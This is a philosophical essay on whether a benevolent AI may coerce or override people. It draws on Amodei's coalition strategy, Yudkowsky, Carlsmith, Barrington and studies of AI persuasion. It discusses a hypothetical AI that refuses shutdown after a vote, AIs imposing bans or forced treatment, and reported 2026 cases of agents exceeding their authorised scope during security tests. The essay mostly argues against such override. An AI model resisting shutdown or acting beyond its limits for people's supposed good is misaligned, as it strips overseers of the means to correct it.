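Amodei accepts much more pressure on governments than on individuals. To prevent dictatorships from gaining the advantage, he proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly while blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to advanced chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority ("the stick") and share AI's benefits ("the carrot") with countries that support its strategy to promote democracy. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition to receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy.

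Whether this is an offer or a threat depends on the baseline. A country that has never had AI-designed drugs can turn them down and be no worse off than before, so by Nozick's ordinary baseline the conditional promise of drugs is an offer. But Amodei also writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI did little for the developing world, and that everyone's children equally deserve protection from preventable disease. If sick children have a right to the drugs, withholding them because of their government's foreign policy leaves the children worse off than they ought to be. By the moral baseline that is a threat, and the people it harms most did not choose their rulers.

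Chips are different, because many countries could buy them if the coalition did not interfere. Telling such a country that it will lose access unless it cooperates is a threat by the ordinary baseline too, though the threat may be justified if the country would use the chips to repress its people. Military superiority is clearly a threat if the coalition would attack countries that keep competing. If the coalition would fight only in self-defence, its superiority deters aggression without threatening peaceful countries. Amodei does not specify which he means. The coalition could avoid much of the difficulty by sharing medicines and better crops unconditionally and attaching conditions only to chips and military cooperation.

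*Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary on the essay, describes a second stage in which the coalition uses AI to defeat the autocracies' censorship. Amodei imagines everyone carrying an AI adviser that helps dissidents organise and that dictators cannot block. This would override a government but leave its citizens freer to decide what to read. It would also give a dictator a reason to refuse the medicines if he thought they came from the people trying to remove him. The CIA's sham vaccination drive in Pakistan showed how much damage such suspicion can do when it has some basis.

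Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony". He argues that it would damage America's own security, mainly because nobody yet knows how to control the systems the coalition would be racing to build.

Amodei's 2026 essays put more emphasis on the dangers of such power. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January, warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that its institutions might not be mature enough to wield it. Amodei had been warning of catastrophic risks for years (Fortune, 2026). According to the technology news site The Decoder, his central demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

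In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei keeps the coalition and is more open about the pressure on countries to join. He writes that democracies should make it "less and less attractive" to stay outside, and that members should share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. The emphasis has moved from military superiority to mutual defence, and members would have to reject AI-powered repression. He adds that each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs. That authority might mean little in practice to a small country that could lose its supply of chips by refusing, though a defender can reply that no country has a right to another's best technology. The paper does not return to the opt-out problem.

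### Why a benevolent AI might override people

Someone who cares about the sick may ask why a benevolent AI would wait for permission. Malaria alone kills roughly 1,700 people a day. If an AI had a safe way to stop those deaths but spent a year negotiating, hundreds of thousands of people would die in that time. The AI might also notice dangers that people had missed, such as a new virus that still looked harmless.

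Suppose an AI runs a country's hospitals well, but a talented politician convinces most voters that it is dangerous, and they vote to switch it off. The AI correctly predicts that this will kill many people and refuses to shut down. Or suppose an AI bans human drivers to end road deaths, forces psychiatric treatment on people it expects to become terrorists, or moves whole populations apart to stop a war. Even if the AI has its facts right in every case, most people may still object.

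These cases need different answers. Human drivers kill other people, so a legislature could ban human driving under Mill's harm principle after a public debate. Forced treatment restrains someone for a crime he has not committed, and moving a population by force can be a war crime. An AI that refuses to be switched off takes away people's means of correcting its other decisions.

Voters would also struggle to tell a benevolent refusal to be switched off from a dangerous one. Suppose, for illustration, that nine AI systems in ten are safe and resist only when the vote to switch them off is a mistake, which happens one time in ten. The tenth is dangerous and always resists. In 100 such votes, safe systems would resist 9 times and dangerous ones 10 times, so more than half of the systems that resisted would be dangerous. A benevolent AI that understood this would have a strong reason to let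 people switch it off. The reason would be weaker if the AI could prove its case in a way outsiders could check, but then it could probably persuade them too.

The argument from lives lost also assumes that the remedy works and that force would deliver it sooner. In 1976, Indian officials acted on a forecast of hunger that harvests were already contradicting. An AI might forecast far better than they did, but the people it overruled would still need a way to find out when it was wrong.

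### Acting on what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, proposed a way for a very powerful AI to act for people without simply obeying them. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A but his "volition" is box B, since he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

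The AI would predict what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would then act where those predicted wishes strongly agreed. Yudkowsky calls a predicted wish "short distance" if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it, and "long distance" if the person today would find it incomprehensible.

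A mother who refuses the measles vaccine only because she has heard that it causes autism is much like Fred, because her wish to protect her child stays the same when she learns the facts. A Jain pilgrim who objects to vaccination on religious grounds is less like Fred, because the AI might predict his consent only by predicting that he would give up part of his religion.

Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should stop if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are bad at making such predictions for each other and too fond of interfering for someone else's good. He allows the AI to go further because it might examine Fred's mind directly. At first he wanted the AI to need more agreement to impose something than to prevent something, and he thought a strong wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused wish held by 60%. But before publishing he demoted these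 rules to possible features of a later world, because they might make the programmers' early mistakes too hard to correct.

He also considered letting the AI follow each person's volition separately, which would avoid what he called a "tyranny of the extrapolated majority". He rejected this as a starting point because a collective could later choose individual freedom, but separate individuals could never rewrite their shared rules. As a safeguard, he suggested a "Last Judge" to review the predicted outcome and approve or veto it. He was unsure about this, since many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000.

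The philosopher Isaiah Berlin had warned in 1958 that rulers who claim to know what a person's "real" self wants can ignore what he actually says and call the result freedom. Yudkowsky can reply that handing Fred an empty box does not respect him either. That reply is persuasive for Fred, who can open box B and confirm that he wanted it. But the Jain pilgrim may never become the person whose consent the AI predicted, so he may have no way to confirm that the AI was right about him.

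### Boundaries and fixed limits

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the American philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI with good values should do more than pursue good outcomes. Clippy is an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Carlsmith points out that a strict utilitarian with enough power might also get rid of human bodies, since they are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure. Both lack "niceness", which for him includes giving some weight to what others want simply because they want it.

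Carlsmith imagines a group of law-abiding people who spend their money on paperclips and stack them in their gardens. Their neighbours may think this a waste, but liberal societies leave such people alone. He calls wanting to control what others do within their own sphere a "meddling preference". He says it can be right to cross the boundary of that sphere, but often because doing so prevents another violation inside it, such as child abuse or genocide. He warns that the more differences in values people accept as grounds for force, the more they invite either violence or uniformity.

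On this view, an AI should not force a life-extending drug on a man who would rather grow old, however much he would gain. A parent who refuses polio drops is a harder case, because the child is a separate person and the virus can infect the neighbours. Carlsmith admits that liberal societies have not settled where to draw these boundaries, and that respecting them does not guarantee a good future, since people could respect every boundary and still let love and beauty disappear.

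Limits on an AI protect people less if it can cross them whenever the benefit is large enough. In *Absolutist AI* (2023), the philosopher Mitchell Barrington therefore argues for training systems with limits that no amount of good can outweigh, which Nozick called side constraints. A system with a side constraint against killing would not sacrifice a few people to cure millions. Barrington thinks absolute limits would also make it easier for people to correct an AI or shut it down.

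Risk makes absolute limits hard to apply. A rule against any chance of killing someone would stop an AI from sending vaccines by lorry, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal crash. If the AI's designers allow a risk of one in a million per journey, they must also decide whether a thousand journeys count as one act, with a total risk of about one in a thousand. An absolute ban on coercion is also a problem because quarantine sometimes requires force. Designers could forbid the AI to coerce anyone on its own initiative and leave quarantine to elected governments, which people can vote out.

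### Who decides what the AI will allow?

An AI can restrict people without threatening them. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, give the example of a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat because of its ethical rules. If this is coercion, they say, the coercer is whoever set the rules, and the AI is only the means. They use "coercion" more broadly than Nozick did, to mean restricting someone's freedom to act as she wants.

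Even in this broad sense, the assistant does not coerce the shopper if she can easily use another AI or buy the meat herself. She is like someone whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. Her situation changes if everyone has to shop through the same system. Competition between differently designed AIs can therefore protect shoppers, but it would not help villagers affected by a mosquito release, because they all have to live with the same mosquitoes.

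If people have no way out, a vote might justify the rules. Reasonable people disagree about ethics and nobody can prove that one set of rules is correct, so letting everyone affected decide may seem fairest. Steingrüber and Baum object that someone has to choose the voting procedure before the first vote, and people can reasonably object to that choice. They add that people who disagree deeply may agree on so little that the designers still have to fill in most of the rules.

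The main alternative is to rely on experts, who could maximise expected choiceworthiness. They would score each act under several moral theories, then weight each score by how likely they think the theory is to be true. Suppose they give 80% credence to a theory under which forcing a cure on people scores +10, and 20% to one under which it scores −100. The total is 8 − 20 = −12, so under this method the AI should not use force. If the cure were three times as valuable under the first theory, the total would be 24 − 20 = +4, and the AI should use force. Unlike Barrington's absolute limits, this method protects people who refuse the cure only while its benefits are small enough.

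Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgment with public participation and preventing any one AI from becoming the only option. This is sensible for shopping assistants and chatbots, but harder to apply to an AI that runs a country's hospitals, where competition may be impractical and a bad decision can kill people before the next vote.

### If power is no longer spread out

The smallpox campaign needed thousands of local workers, and the help of Indian politicians and police to surround a village. All of them could refuse. An AI that did the work of vaccinators and police officers would remove many of those checks. Amodei raises the same worry about drone armies, because human soldiers are more likely than machines to object to an unlawful order. He thinks a country with powerful AI facing one without it could be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen.

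Carlsmith observes that the practical benefits of liberal tolerance often depend on a rough balance of power. People with different values keep the peace partly because fighting would hurt everyone. If one side could win easily, only its ethics would hold it back. He still doubts that tolerance will lose its usefulness soon, since humans and AI systems may have comparable power for long enough to settle on fair rules. Bales's point about motives also applies, because a very strong AI might gain little from controlling people.

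Britain could compel measles vaccination but does not, so a government's restraint does not always come from weakness. But its ministers face elections and courts, and need doctors to carry out their policies. This division of power within the state protects people who refuse vaccination, even though none of them is nearly as powerful as the government. Amodei's proposals for AI would extend that division. He suggests giving a court or a legal review panel an "off switch" as one way to keep autonomous weapons accountable. He would also ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the country and give anyone facing government action access to an AI as capable as the government's. He thinks AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

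### Persuasion in place of force

The case for force depends on premise 4, that no milder means will win over people who refuse a remedy. If AI could persuade them, this premise would fail more often and the case would weaken. Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against skilled human persuaders in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026. The AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than stated opinions, but agreeing to give to charity is not much like giving up a long-held fear of vaccines.

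The results for vaccines are less impressive. Sehgal and colleagues (2025) recruited 930 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain who were hesitant about the HPV vaccine, which prevents most cervical cancers. They randomly assigned the parents to read nothing, read official health material, or talk for three minutes with one of two AI chatbots. The chatbots raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale compared with reading nothing. But they did no better than the official material, and their effect had faded 15 days later, while the material's effect lasted at least 45 days. The conversations were very short, and the trial measured intentions rather than vaccinations. A longer conversation could do better, as Bhakti Dastane did in Bihar by spending days with one family.

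Longer exchanges about conspiracy theories had more lasting effects. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed in with an AI that responded to the specific evidence they gave. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A fact-checker rated nearly all of a sample of the AI's claims as true. This suggests that good information can weaken some firmly held false beliefs, though most participants still believed their theory to some extent.

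Persuasion becomes manipulation when it gets people to agree by deceiving them or by exploiting weaknesses in how they think. A useful test is whether the persuasion would still work if the person knew what the AI was doing and why. Telling a father how many children measles kills passes this test, but inventing a local death or timing the message for when he is most tired and anxious fails it. Israel's polio campaign would have partly failed, because many parents took part without understanding that the drops were meant to protect other people.

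In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 AI models persuaded nearly 77,000 people. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A health ministry that rewarded an AI only for the number of people it persuaded could therefore end up with an AI that makes false claims, even if no official had asked for them.

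An AI could also mislead millions of people, whereas a doctor who misleads patients affects a few hundred, and it could then persuade the critics who noticed. A ministry can reduce this danger by publishing its instructions to the AI, letting outsiders check the AI's claims and allowing people to end the conversation for good. People need that last option because, as the polio teams in India showed, repeated visits can put pressure on a family that has already refused.

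### Developers' rules and agents' behaviour

AI companies have written some of these limits into the documents that guide their models. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to avoid manipulation. It forbids them ever to help a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power. It also tells them, for now, to put human oversight ahead of their own ethical judgment, partly because training may have given them bad values without anyone noticing. A model that followed this would let people switch it off even if it thought they were wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to stay within an agreed scope and not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality.

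In 2026 some agents exceeded their authorised scope. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their systems had broken into outside organisations' computers during security tests. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a model's release because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

These incidents show that a written rule cannot by itself guarantee that a system will stop where people have told it to. They are not examples of benevolent override, because none of the agents was trying to force a cure on anyone. Amodei wants outside experts to test the most powerful models for loss of control, among other dangers, and governments to be able to block unsafe ones. Blocking a model would also be coercion, but of its developers, whose mistakes could harm people who never agreed to the risk.
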